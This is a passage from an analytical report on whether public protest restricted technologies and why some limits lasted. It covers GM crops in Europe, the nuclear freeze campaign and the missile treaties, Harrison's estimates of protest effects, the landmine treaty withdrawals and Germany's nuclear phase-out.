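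Both sides are dissatisfied. Breakthrough Institute's *Global Shifts in Plant Biotech Regulations* objects that the treatment of weedkiller-tolerant crops will discourage farmers from ploughing less, which such crops have made easier in the United States. EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026) reports opponents' complaint that Parliament failed to protect farmers, consumers and breeders. Ingredients Network reported that the German consumer federation had earlier cited a study by the country's nature agency that found the exemption criteria scientifically untenable. The opponents lost this vote even though GM food had remained unpopular for years. According to Nanowerk, opponents of GM food outnumbered supporters three to one in the 2010 Eurobarometer.

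### The dispute over merit

*Prospects for Transatlantic Cooperation in Biotech Policy* (2022), from ITIF, an American think tank that favours lighter regulation, blames EU rules on GM crops for a general collapse of agricultural biotechnology in Europe. It says that researchers found it almost impossible to get permission for field trials and that university laboratories abandoned the subject. The rules must have contributed to this decline, although supermarkets' refusal to stock GM food would have discouraged investors even under a looser law.

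European shoppers probably lost little by going without the first generation of GM crops. Bernauer cites a calculation that a worldwide switch to GM varieties would lower prices by at most 4.9 percent for maize and 1.7 percent for soybeans. The larger loss may be crops that nobody developed because they had no European market, but their value is very hard to estimate.

The critics' most serious charge is that Europe's restrictions harmed poorer countries. Bernauer writes that many developing countries refused help with agricultural biotechnology because they feared losing exports to Europe, and that European governments were reluctant to include it in their aid. In 2002, during a food shortage, Zambia rejected American maize that might have been genetically modified. European attitudes were only part of the reason for such decisions, because African governments had their own doubts about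 safety. GM crops still spread widely outside Europe. By 2016 Brazil, Argentina and India together had 46 percent of the world's GM acreage, and Europe was buying Brazilian and Argentine soya for its livestock. The harm probably fell mainly on countries that grew food for European shoppers or relied on European aid.

Defenders of the rules can argue, without showing that GM food is dangerous, that people are entitled to know what they are eating and to refuse it for any reason. Gaskell thought that the lack of labels, and therefore of choice, was the public's crucial concern in 1999. This argument is strong, but it supports labels better than it supports bans, because labels let each shopper decide, while a ban on growing a crop also takes the choice away from farmers who want to plant it.

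Another defence is that nobody knew enough to be confident. Issues in Science and Technology's *Regulating Genetic Engineering* denies that scientists have reached a genuine consensus on the safety of these products, and argues that complaints about excessive regulation assume complete knowledge of the risks. Caution was easy to justify in 1996, soon after experts had misjudged BSE. It is harder to justify for the same crops now that people and livestock in the Americas have eaten them for three decades without any established harm to health. But research on one crop cannot settle the safety of every later one, which is a reason to assess each individually, as the 1990 law already required.

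The same article accuses biotechnology companies of inconsistency, because they describe genetic engineering as routine when they discuss safety and as a radical innovation when they want patents. The companies can reply that an invention may be both new and safe. But the accusation also reflects a worry about a few companies controlling the world's seeds, which safety tests cannot resolve. Strict approval rules may even have increased that control, since large companies can afford long procedures more easily than small ones.

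The campaign's success does not settle any of these arguments, because campaigners could have used the same methods whether or not a crop was harmful. Supermarkets withdrew GM ingredients because they feared losing customers, and ministers could vote against a crop without convincing a scientific committee.

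## The nuclear freeze movement and whether protest can limit a weapon states want

European campaigners could keep GM crops out of their own fields whatever American farmers planted, but the nuclear freeze campaign needed two hostile governments to stop expanding their arsenals at the same time, and both thought their security depended on these weapons. The campaign never won a freeze, though within ten years the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed a whole class of missiles and agreed to cut their long-range forces. Historians still disagree about how much the protesters contributed to these reductions.

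### What Forsberg asked for

In April 1980 four peace organisations published Randall Forsberg's *Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race*. She asked the superpowers to adopt "a mutual freeze on the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons", which she described as a "verifiable first step" towards smaller arsenals. The freeze would also cover missiles, and new aircraft built mainly to deliver the weapons. Each side could maintain its existing weapons and replace worn-out ones until later talks reduced them.

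According to the National Academies, the United States had proposed a narrower freeze, on strategic missiles and bombers, in 1964, but the Soviet Union refused because the freeze would have kept it behind the United States.

In *Bilateral nuclear-weapon freeze*, a 1982 *Scientific American* article, Forsberg argued that a complete halt would be easier to verify than a partial one. If a treaty allows 1,000 missiles, the other side has to count them all, but under a complete halt one new missile is proof of cheating. In *Nuclear Freeze*, a 1982 briefing for Congress, Lowenthal and Freedman were less confident. They thought satellites and other remote methods could detect new deployments and full missile tests. Component tests and work inside factories were much harder to detect, and the Soviet Union had often resisted inspections on its territory.

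### Why a simple demand spread

Forsberg told Time that the goal "had to be simple, effective and bilateral in order to involve people". Peace groups had already been calling for an American halt, which opponents could dismiss as unilateral disarmament. She removed that objection by making the halt mutual, and she did so without asking anyone to trust the Soviet Union.

The wording also suited local politics. Hundreds of town meetings could vote on nearly the same sentence without debating the range of a missile. Common Dreams' *Framing Matters* (2012), an account by a supporter, attributes much of the idea's power to its clarity. The Heritage Foundation's *The Hard Facts the Nuclear Freeze Ignores* (1982), which opposed the freeze, also called simplicity one of the movement's key selling points, but argued that the yes-or-no choice hid any conditions voters had.

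The freeze passed its first test in November 1980, winning in 59 of the 62 western Massachusetts towns that voted on it. The organisers then worked hard to look respectable. According to Wittner, they turned down offices on the East Coast and put their headquarters in St. Louis.

Ronald Reagan's administration probably drew more people to the freeze movement than any slogan did. It planned the largest peacetime increase in military spending the country had seen, its officials talked about limited and survivable nuclear war, and it did not begin talks on long-range weapons until June 1982.

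### The size of the movement

By March 1982, 159 of 180 Vermont town meetings had backed a nuclear freeze. Estimates of the crowd at the New York rally that June range from Time's 500,000 to nearly a million in later accounts. Chapman and Kramer (1982), in *Huge turnout for anti-nuke rally*, reported "more than half a million", while another article on the same page gave "more than 700,000". Even by the lowest estimate, it was the largest political demonstration in the United States up to that time.

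Counts of the 1982 referendums also differ. Lowenthal and Freedman report that the freeze won 25 of 28 state and local ballots that November. Wittner, who includes a September vote in Wisconsin and more localities, counts ten states, the District of Columbia and 37 cities and counties. The freeze won in nine of those states and in all but three of the localities. About a third of the American electorate could vote on the freeze.

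Opinion polls in 1982 and 1983 found about 72 percent in favour of a freeze and 20 percent against. Votes were often closer. Ballotpedia's *New Jersey Public Question No. 1 (1982)* records 66 percent support in that state, but the measure passed with only 52 percent in California, where Reagan had campaigned against it, and Arizona rejected it. Support evidently shrank once voters heard the case against a freeze, although most places still voted in favour.

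The case against a freeze was serious. Reagan said the Soviet Union had a "definite margin of superiority" that a freeze would make permanent. Lowenthal and Freedman found the balance more mixed: the Soviet Union had more launchers and newer missiles, while the United States had more warheads and more accurate ones. The Soviet advantage was clearer in Europe. The Soviet Union had already deployed the SS-20, a mobile missile that could reach Western Europe, and the American missiles meant to match it had not arrived. Senator Henry Jackson warned that if the two sides froze first, "Western Europe is left naked" (Time's *Congress and the White House agonize over arms control*).

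### The House says yes and the Senate says no

In March 1982 Senators Edward Kennedy and Mark Hatfield, the movement's most prominent elite allies, introduced a freeze resolution. The White House responded by helping Jackson and Senator John Warner write a rival resolution, which also called for a "freeze", but only after both sides had cut their forces to equal levels. The rival resolution attracted 61 Senate sponsors. On 5 August the House of Representatives chose a similar substitute over an immediate freeze by 204 votes to 202.

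Robert McFarlane, later Reagan's national security adviser, told Wittner that officials organised "a huge effort" against the campaign. He led a group from the CIA, the Pentagon and other agencies that sent speakers around the country. In November Reagan claimed that "foreign agents" had helped start the movement. The FBI found no evidence that the Soviet Union directed it.

On 4 May 1983, after the Democrats had gained seats in the 1982 elections, the House passed a freeze resolution by 278 votes to 149. Opponents had amended it so heavily that they claimed victory too. One amendment would end any freeze if reductions did not follow within a set period. Reagan still rejected the resolution, and on 31 October the Republican-controlled Senate set aside Kennedy's version by 58 votes to 40.

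The freeze resolution would not have been binding, and House members voted differently when money was at stake. Within three weeks of the freeze vote, the House endorsed the Scowcroft Commission's recommendations, which included deploying the MX, a new missile with ten warheads. President Reagan thanked members of both parties (Reagan Library, 1983). In July, an attempt to remove money for buying the MX failed by 207 votes to 220 (Voteview, *98th Congress > House > Vote 248*).

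### What changed without a freeze

Reagan's language changed first. On 17 April 1982, five weeks after Kennedy and Hatfield introduced their resolution, he said in a radio address that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". He told people protesting against nuclear war, "I'm with you." The timing strongly suggests that the protests influenced the speech, but such words were easy to say, and his weapons programme continued.

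American negotiating offers also changed. In May 1982 Reagan proposed cutting ballistic missile warheads by at least a third and promised not to undercut SALT II, an arms treaty he had condemned and the Senate had never approved. In 1983 moderate senators who disliked both the freeze and Reagan's position proposed a "build-down", under which each side would scrap two old warheads for every new one. The administration added a version of it to its own proposals that autumn. The freeze movement had made some alternative to Reagan's first offer politically useful, though it had not asked for a build-down.

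The effect on spending is more doubtful. Congress eventually limited the MX to 50 missiles in silos, half the number the Scowcroft Commission had recommended. But Lowenthal and Freedman describe some of the opposition to the MX as unrelated to the freeze. In March 1982 a Senate subcommittee voted 9–0 to withhold money for building the missile until the administration chose a suitable way to base it. The freeze movement is more clearly linked to Congress's 1985 ban on testing anti-satellite weapons against objects in space. Freeze campaigners had been asking Congress since 1983 to cut off funding for these tests if the Soviet Union also held back. In 1992 Hatfield, by then working with other senators, helped pass a nine-month halt to nuclear tests, which later presidents extended.

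In December 1987 Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles and let each other's inspectors watch. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), signed in 1991, limited each side to 6,000 long-range warheads under its counting rules.

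Wittner concludes that the campaign had achieved its objectives by the early 1990s, because both countries had stopped testing, developing and deploying nuclear weapons. This is overstated, since the United States kept installing new Trident II missiles in submarines through the 1990s. But the treaties also went further than a freeze by removing the SS-20s, which a freeze would have left in place until later negotiations.

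### The dispute over Reagan's turn

Reagan had opposed every arms agreement his predecessors negotiated, yet he signed one of the most far-reaching. In *Peace through strength*, Peterson (2011) argues that historians of Reagan play down the threat the freeze posed to him in 1982 and 1983, while former campaigners dominate the writing on the movement. He thinks Wittner gives the movement too much credit. The order of events rules out some of the simpler explanations of why Reagan signed.

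| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 1981 | Reagan commits himself to talks on missiles in Europe |
| November 1981 | He offers to cancel the new American missiles if the SS-20s go |
| March–April 1982 | Freeze resolution in Congress; Reagan says nuclear war cannot be won |
| March 1983 | Reagan announces the Strategic Defense Initiative |
| November 1983 | Able Archer exercise; American missiles reach Europe; Soviet negotiators walk out |
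| January 1984 | Reagan gives a conciliatory speech on the Soviet Union |
| March 1985 | Gorbachev takes power |
| October 1986 | Reagan and Gorbachev discuss abolishing nuclear weapons at Reykjavik |
| December 1987 | INF Treaty |

**Public pressure.** Officials' own words are the best evidence for Wittner's view. McFarlane said the White House saw the freeze as a partisan threat "that could affect the election" in 1984. David Gergen, Reagan's communications director, recalled that many colleagues thought it "a dagger pointed at the heart of the administration's defense program". Gergen's remark appears in a 1998 book by the political scientist Jeffrey Knopf, who also credits protest with helping to push American presidents into negotiations. Secretary of State George Shultz wrote in his memoirs that Reagan told him in the autumn of 1983 that "if things get hotter and hotter and arms control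 remains an issue", he might propose eliminating all nuclear weapons to the Soviet leader.

Reagan's first concessions, however, came before the freeze had much national support, and Western Europe influenced them more than the freeze did. In 1979 NATO had decided to deploy American missiles there while offering talks on limiting them. History News Network quotes Reagan's recollection that his first secretary of state, Alexander Haig, wanted negotiations soon, partly because of "growing political sentiment in favor of unilateral disarmament" in Europe. After the West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, visited in May 1981, Reagan promised to give the talks as much weight as the missiles.

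That October at least 250,000 people demonstrated in Bonn. In November Reagan offered to cancel the deployment if the Soviet Union removed its SS-20s, a proposal that became known as the zero option. Wittner counts the offer among the results of protest in Europe and America, and a retired American arms negotiator accepted his broad argument at a discussion of his work reported by the Wilson Center. But several of Reagan's officials liked the offer because they expected the Soviet Union to refuse it, which it did. Larger demonstrations in 1983 did not stop the United States from deploying its missiles in Europe.

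Reagan's remark to Shultz also supports the explanation that he was acting on his own beliefs. The freeze campaign was asking for a halt, and he did not need to suggest abolition, which horrified his advisers, just to calm it. Martin Anderson, one of those advisers, later wrote that Reagan had been troubled since a 1979 visit to an air defence headquarters, where he learned that the United States could not stop even one incoming missile. Protest can't explain why he went further towards abolition at Reykjavik in 1986, when the movement was already fading, than he had at its peak. But his beliefs don't explain why he began reassuring the public in April 1982, after more than a year in which his administration had done the opposite.

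In November 1983 NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer. Some historians believe Soviet leaders feared that the exercise was cover for a real attack, and that Reagan changed course when he learned of their fear. The Week's *The Soviet War Scare of 1983* adds that at about the same time he learned from a briefing on the war plans that even a "winnable" nuclear war would kill at least 60 million people.

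A secret review for the White House later concluded that the exercise might have put relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger", according to documents that History News Network describes. Miles (2020) disputes this in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, using Eastern bloc archives. He found that the Soviet programme for detecting a surprise attack was nowhere near operational and that Warsaw Pact observers watched the exercise calmly. The Heritage Foundation's *"1983" and "The Brink" Review* reports that Gorbachev, then a member of the Politburo, remembered no alert.

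Reagan's policy depended more on whether he believed Soviet leaders were frightened than on whether they really were. In *Diary Entry*, Reagan (1983) wrote on 18 November that they were "so paranoid about being attacked" that the United States ought to tell them it had no intention of doing so. Five weeks earlier, he had watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, and it left him "greatly depressed". He also dismissed the film as "anti-nuke" propaganda and planned to use it to defend his own policy. These entries make the scare a plausible cause of his conciliatory speech in January 1984, though it cannot have caused the offers of 1981 and 1982.

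ZNetwork quotes George Bush's claim that the Russians "couldn't keep up" with Reagan's military spending and that listening to "nuclear freezers" would have prolonged the Cold War. The INF Treaty partly supports this argument. Soviet leaders rejected the zero option in 1981, when the American missiles were only planned, and accepted it after the missiles arrived. If European protesters had stopped the deployment, the United States would have had much less to trade.

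But the Soviet Union first responded to the missiles by leaving the talks. Three Soviet leaders faced the build-up between 1981 and early 1985, and none made concessions as large as those of their successor, Mikhail Gorbachev.

Gorbachev's rise to power explains the treaties better than anything that happened in Washington. Protesters may have influenced him, since he said that his "new thinking" had absorbed the demands of scientists, doctors and antiwar organisations. But he said this to an American newspaper in 1988 and had reason to flatter his Western admirers, so his actions are better evidence.

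Western scientists had worked for years to reach people like him. The American cardiologist Bernard Lown and Yevgeny Chazov, a doctor who treated Soviet leaders, had founded an international physicians' movement against nuclear war in 1980. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, the group that had sued over CFCs, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to place American seismometers near the Semipalatinsk test site. The Soviet Union had resisted foreign monitoring for decades, so the arrangement was a sign that it might now accept inspectors.

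The physicist Andrei Sakharov had a chance to influence the INF Treaty more directly. Gorbachev had refused to sign any missile agreement unless Reagan restricted his planned defence against missiles. In mid-February 1987 Sakharov told an international forum in Moscow that this condition was a mistake, because such a defence would not work well enough to matter. Gorbachev dropped the condition two weeks later. Alexander Yakovlev, one of his closest advisers, was recommending the same thing privately, so Sakharov may only have helped to make the change respectable. Either way, Gorbachev heard a technical argument from experts, after the mass protests had mostly ended.

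Public pressure probably helped the treaty most before Gorbachev came to power. The protests in Europe helped produce an American offer in 1981 that few officials expected to carry out. When Gorbachev finally accepted it, Reagan could hardly reject his own proposal, and by then he didn't want to.

### How the movement faded

The sociologist David Meyer, who wrote a history of the freeze campaign, argues that American political institutions absorbed its demand. When Reagan took office, he shut out the arms-control experts and moderate politicians who had shaped earlier policy, and many of them joined the movement to pressure him. They gave it publicity and respectability but made its demand vaguer. Once the government was negotiating again, most of them had what they wanted and went back to ordinary politics.

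Events in Congress fit Meyer's account well. By the end of 1982 a politician could support a "freeze" that allowed new missiles, or vote for Kennedy's resolution and then for the MX. Campaigners later demanded an end to money for testing, which removed this ambiguity. But according to the National Academies, the demand also reduced the number of freeze supporters in Congress, because members could no longer vote both ways.

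Reagan also took over part of the movement's moral appeal. In March 1983, six weeks before the House vote, he announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme on missile defences, and said he hoped to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". He now offered voters who feared nuclear war a promise to end the danger without trusting the Soviet Union. Activists and scientists spent much of the following years fighting his plan, which was a different task from winning a halt to all nuclear weapons programmes. Thousands of academics pledged to refuse SDI funding.

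The Democrats adopted the freeze in their 1984 platform, and their candidate, Walter Mondale, lost every state but one. Many issues besides nuclear weapons affected the election, but his defeat ended the campaigners' best hope of a president who agreed with them. Press coverage had already dropped sharply after 1983. In 1987 the freeze campaign merged with SANE, the group that had opposed atmospheric testing a generation earlier. When protesters returned to Central Park in June 1988, about 60,000 came, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988), and some of their signs were about missile defence.

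### The end of the treaties

The INF Treaty lasted 31 years. In 2014 the United States first accused Russia of testing a cruise missile that broke the range limit, which Russia denied. American officials also objected that China, which had never joined, could build such missiles without limit. The United States gave the required six months' notice in February 2019 and left on 2 August. Russia fired a new intermediate-range missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro in November 2024, and in August 2025 it dropped a promise not to deploy such weapons first.

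The limits on long-range weapons lasted longer because governments replaced old agreements with new ones. The last agreement, New START, took effect in 2011 and allowed the United States and Russia 1,550 deployed warheads each. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but said it would respect the limits. The treaty expired in February 2026. Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) recounts that President Donald Trump turned down Vladimir Putin's offer to keep observing the treaty's limits while the two countries negotiated. Trump wanted a new agreement that included China. In August, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) cited a source who said there was no dialogue on the subject.

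Trump, Putin and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). They also repeated that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Croucher's *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (2026) traces that statement to Reagan and Gorbachev's meeting in 1985, but Reagan had first used it in 1982 to answer the freeze movement. The statement has outlasted both treaties, perhaps because it never required any country to give up missiles.

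Most of the reductions have also survived so far. The two countries had roughly 60,000 warheads between them in the mid-1980s, and AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) reports that each now has a little over 5,000. No treaty now prevents either stockpile from growing again, and neither expiry drew crowds like those of 1982.

Some campaigners have gone back to Forsberg's idea. On the anniversary of the New York rally, the Arms Control Association (2025) published an appeal for "a mutual and verifiable halt" to new nuclear weapons. In December 2026 the association's director, Daryl Kimball, proposed that the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France freeze the size of their nuclear forces while they negotiate. China has little more than 600 warheads, about an eighth of the American or Russian total, so it would have the same objection as the Soviet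 Union in 1964 and Reagan in 1982.

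## Comparing the cases: what public pressure added and what made limits last

The nuclear freeze campaign drew by far the largest crowds of the four cases but won no binding limit. The ozone treaty now covers more chemicals than its negotiators first intended, though there were hardly any demonstrations for it. Outsiders affected all four cases, but at different stages, so it helps to distinguish between raising the issue, writing the rule, forcing the decision and defending the rule afterwards.

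### Who did what

Recombinant DNA has two rows because scientists and city residents produced different rules. The nuclear freeze also has two because the treaties that followed it were not what the campaigners had asked for.

| Case | Raised the issue | Wrote the rule | Forced the decision | Defended it later | Still binding in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA: NIH guidelines | Biologists | Biologists | Biologists | NIH | Partly |
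| Recombinant DNA: Cambridge ordinance | Dissident scientists | Citizen review board | City council | Biotechnology companies | Largely |
| Ozone layer | Chemists | Diplomats and their advisers | American officials, after a lawsuit | Expert panels, makers of substitutes | Almost entirely |
| GM crops in Europe | Campaign groups | EU officials | Supermarkets, five governments | National governments | On growing, hardly on imported feed |
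| Nuclear freeze | Peace groups | An arms-control researcher | Nobody | Nobody | Never bound anyone |
| Missile treaties after the freeze | European protesters, NATO governments | Diplomats | Gorbachev | Arms-control experts | Not at all |

Some of these entries are debatable. NIH gave its guidelines their force, but biologists get the credit for the decision because they stopped work before any official told them to. The guidelines count as only "partly" binding because NIH dropped their strictest provisions long ago. Mayor Vellucci made the Cambridge dispute famous, but dissident scientists had started it. DuPont could claim to have forced the ozone decision, but it changed sides only when it expected the United States to regulate anyway.

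Mad cow disease and the press did much to make Europeans worry about GM food, but it was campaign groups that demanded a restriction. Supermarkets share the credit with the five governments because they had removed most GM ingredients from their own products before ministers acted. Wittner would give protesters some of the credit for forcing the missile treaties. This report credits Gorbachev instead, because three Soviet leaders before him had faced the same Western protests and made no comparable concession.

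Outsiders most often contributed by raising the issue. They rarely wrote the rule, and the one lay group that did, in Cambridge, had months to study the subject. GM crops probably would not have been restricted without campaigners, whereas campaigners against CFCs seem only to have made a treaty come sooner.

### Harrison's estimates of what protest added

Charlie Harrison tried to quantify such effects in a summer research project on protests against technology. He chose technologies that had met organised opposition and that resembled AI in who was developing them and why people wanted to stop them. For each outcome, he estimated how many percentage points protest had added to its probability.

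| Outcome | Points added by protest |
|---|---|
| British emissions targets, 2019 | 40–70 |
| Cancellation of the SCoPEx experiment | 30–60 |
| Europe's halt on GM approvals | 30–50 |
| Reagan's move towards arms control | 20–40 |
| Cancellation of the SPICE experiment | 10–30 |
| Germany's nuclear power phase-out | 10–30 |
| National CFC bans, late 1970s | 5–25 |
| Kazakhstan giving up nuclear weapons | 5–15 |
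| Nuclear treaties after the freeze | 5–15 |
| Sweden giving up its bomb | 1–15 |
| Stricter ozone rules from 1990 | 1–10 |

SCoPEx and SPICE were university projects to study cooling the Earth by putting reflective particles into the stratosphere. Harvard planned to test SCoPEx equipment over northern Sweden in 2021, without releasing any particles. Swedish environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents an Indigenous people, demanded that Harvard cancel the flight, and about a month later the project's advisory committee put it on hold. SPICE, a British project, met similar opposition, but its chief scientist blamed its cancellation on a conflict of interest over a patent, so Harrison gave protest less credit for stopping it.

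Harrison spent only two to four hours on most of the cases, but longer on GM crops. He disclosed that he had taken part in AI protests and had tried to limit the effect on his judgement. He also defined protest broadly enough to include open letters, so the high figure for SCoPEx is weak evidence about marches.

Harrison originally measured the effect of protest as 100 percent minus the chance that the restriction would have happened without protests. A commenter objected that this overstates the effect by treating the outcome as certain once people had protested. Harrison agreed and switched to the counterfactual effect, the chance with protests minus the chance without them. His "5–15" is a range of uncertainty about that single difference, though another reader took it to mean a 5 percent chance with protests and 15 percent without.

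The ranges are educated guesses, and a few hours' reading cannot justify bounds as narrow as 5 and 15. The order of the estimates is more believable than their exact values. Harrison gives protest the most credit where one institution or government could grant the demand alone, and the least where rival states had to agree. That fits the contrast between GM crops and the freeze.

Some of the figures also depend on which outcome he chose. He credits protest with at most 25 points for the American ban on CFC sprays, but most companies had dropped CFCs before the ban, so the boycott probably did more to reduce their use than to change the law. In Kazakhstan, he estimated the movement's effect on the weapons the country inherited from the Soviet Union, but American money and diplomacy did much to remove them. The movement probably had a larger effect on nuclear testing, its original target.

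### Six explanations for durability

Six features might explain why some limits lasted, though each fits at least one case poorly: legal force, inspection, firms that profit from the rule, many veto points, scheduled strengthening and a lasting constituency.

Legal force alone did not determine which limits lasted. NIH's guidelines are only a condition on grants, yet they have lasted fifty years and outlived the missile treaties. Law did help in Europe, where the unofficial halt on GM approvals ended in 2004 but the labelling laws that replaced it remain. Officials had to keep refusing approvals to maintain the halt, but the laws stay in force until someone repeals them. The INF Treaty, however, allowed a member to leave on six months' notice, so its legal status did little to preserve it once one government wanted to leave.

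The INF Treaty is also the case that least supports inspection as a way to make limits last. It gave inspectors unusual access to military sites, and it still collapsed. Continuing the inspections in Russia past their scheduled end in 2001 could not have resolved the American complaint that China was free to build the same missiles, although a supporter could say that the trouble began only after the inspectors left. The Biological Weapons Convention is better evidence for inspection, because it had no inspections and the Soviet Union cheated on it for years. Inspection can expose a member that cheats, but it doesn't give a state that wants to leave a treaty any reason to stay.

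Makers of CFC substitutes and biotechnology companies in Greater Boston both came to want rules that bound them. Europe's limits on growing GM crops have lasted with little support from companies, so they fit worst with the idea that a rule needs firms that profit from it. Seed companies lost sales, and food manufacturers gained from uniform labelling rules but got almost nothing from a ban on planting. Companies that support restricting one product also may not support restricting their next one. DuPont gave up CFCs and then invested in HCFCs, which governments had to restrict too.

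A rule is also likely to last if many people can block its removal. The ozone treaty is the exception, because a two-thirds majority can change its timetables for every member, and members have used that power to tighten them. Vetoes preserve whatever happens when no decision is reached. Deadlock kept new GM crops out of Europe because they needed permission, but it defeated the freeze in the United States because weapons programmes went ahead unless Congress and the president stopped them.

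Regular reviews made the ozone treaty stricter because the evidence of damage kept getting worse. NIH also reviewed its guidelines, but the evidence led it to relax them, so recombinant DNA is the case that least supports scheduled strengthening. Yet relaxing the guidelines may have helped them survive, because scientists and companies would have had much more reason to fight the 1976 rules if those rules had still applied in 1990.

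Of these cases, New START least fits the idea that a rule needs a lasting constituency, meaning an organised group that will defend it. Arms-control specialists had defended nuclear treaties for half a century and were still doing so as this one expired, but they had no way to penalise Trump or Putin for letting it lapse. By contrast, the Cambridge companies could threaten to build elsewhere, and European governments that opposed GM crops could vote against them.

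Another thing the lasting limits had in common was that the people who could have ended them never saw much advantage in doing so. European farmers had little invested in GM seed, CFC users had substitutes, and NIH loosened its rules until researchers could easily work under them. Nuclear missiles were different because their value to each state depended on what its rivals were doing. If this explanation is right, a restriction is most at risk when circumstances make the technology valuable again, even if the restriction's legal terms and supporters have not changed.

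### The landmine treaty as a fresh test

The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines is a good test of that explanation because military circumstances changed sharply after governments signed it. These mines explode when a person steps on or near them, and they can kill civilians for decades after a war.

By the mid-1990s, UN talks had produced only modest limits on landmines, because every participating state had to agree. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) recounts that the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a coalition of campaign groups, wanted a complete ban. In October 1996, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, hosted a conference of 50 states and ended it by inviting governments back to Ottawa within fourteen months to sign a finished treaty. A group of small and middle-sized countries negotiated it outside the UN's disarmament bodies, so the major military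 powers could not block it. In December 1997, 122 countries signed.

The campaigners supplied expertise as well as pressure. EU Non-Proliferation E-Learning's *Anti-personnel landmines* says that humanitarian groups working in mined countries had collected first-hand information about casualties and became the experts on the subject. It also notes that the end of the Cold War had reduced the military threat to many countries and left smaller states freer to ignore the great powers. The campaign thus had good evidence, a well-placed ally in Axworthy, and a demand that had recently become easier for many states to accept.

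Members promise never to use, make, keep or transfer the mines. They have four years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear their land. According to Landmine Monitor (2025), the campaign's annual research report, 94 members have destroyed more than 55 million mines. Greece missed its deadline for destroying stocks in 2008 and Ukraine missed its own in 2010, and both still hold stocks.

The mine ban treaty's effect on the use of mines is harder to measure. Peace Science Digest's *Influencing Armed Nonstate Actors to Comply with Humanitarian Norms* summarises a 2018 statistical study by Gleditsch and colleagues. Governments that had signed the treaty were less likely to use mines, but governments that had not used mines before were also more likely to sign. Once the researchers allowed for this, signing had no separate effect. Rebel groups that signed a parallel pledge did become less likely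 to use mines.

The same study found that governments used mines less when more countries had ratified the treaty, so the treaty may have worked through its general reputation rather than through each signature. Bower similarly argues in *Norms Without the Great Powers* that the treaty set a standard that changed the behaviour even of non-members such as the United States. The American record partly supports him. Abramson (2026) reports in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* that the United States did not produce new mines and used them only once, in Afghanistan in 2002. But its moratorium on exporting mines began in 1992, five years before the treaty, so the treaty cannot have caused that part of its restraint. In late 2024 the United States announced that it would send Ukraine mines that the treaty bans. In December 2025 its defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered a new policy that allows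 American forces to use mines anywhere.

By then, Russia's invasion of Ukraine had changed how its neighbours valued landmines. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the treaty on 27 December 2025, and Finland and Poland followed early in 2026. These were the first withdrawals in the treaty's history, according to *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026) from the mine-clearance charity MAG. Finland's president said in *Statement by President of the Republic of Finland Alexander Stubb on withdrawal* that his country faced no immediate military threat but had a long border with Russia and had seen how Russia was fighting.

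Public pressure in Finland worked against the mine ban treaty. The European Correspondent's *We want our mines back* reports that more than 50,000 people, including prominent figures in foreign and defence policy, signed a citizens' initiative to leave it. Parliament later voted 157 to 18 to withdraw (Guilbert, 2025).

The treaty's legal force did little to hold these governments, because they could leave on six months' notice. A country at war cannot withdraw, so Ukraine announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty instead. The other members replied that the treaty does not allow suspension, but Landmine Monitor found growing signs that Ukraine was using mines anyway. The long-running campaign against landmines, which had won a Nobel Peace Prize and still published an annual count of casualties, did not prevent the withdrawals either.

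A thesis by Ozturk compared the United States, Turkey and Cuba to see why the campaign succeeded with some governments and failed with others. It found that the severity of a country's security crisis could block the campaign or clear the way for it, while the standing of the anti-mine norm at home had no apparent direct effect. The withdrawals fit that finding, but Norway and Lebanon complicate it. Norway also borders Russia but has stayed in the treaty, the exception among Russia's European neighbours according to Reuters' *Poland can mine border within 48 hours after Ottawa Convention exit* (2026). Lebanon, which has been at war far more recently than Finland, joined as others were leaving. Both governments may have seen little value in mines, since Norway's border with Russia is short and mines would do little against the air strikes that Lebanon mostly faces. Norway also helped to create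 the treaty and had more of its reputation at stake.

Destroying the stocks has made it slower and more expensive to start using mines again. Finland, which had dismantled more than a million, now plans to resume production, as do Lithuania and Poland. The delay may be short, since Polish prime minister Donald Tusk said in February 2026 that Poland would be able to mine its eastern border within 48 hours if a threat emerged.

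ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports that 162 countries still belong to the treaty. Only five members, or 3 percent, have left, but that figure makes the treaty look safer than it is. Those five had some of the strongest reasons to want mines, while many of the others probably give up little by staying. The campaign almost certainly made a complete ban in the 1990s much more likely, but it had much less influence over governments that later expected to fight Russia.

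### Germany's nuclear phase-out

Germany's decision to give up nuclear power survived a similar shock. The anti-nuclear movement was in a stronger position than the landmine campaigners because it had produced a party that could enter government. Protests against reactors in the 1970s helped create the Greens, whose competition for votes pushed the larger Social Democratic Party to oppose nuclear power. The two parties governed together from 1998 to 2005 and passed a law to close the reactors gradually.

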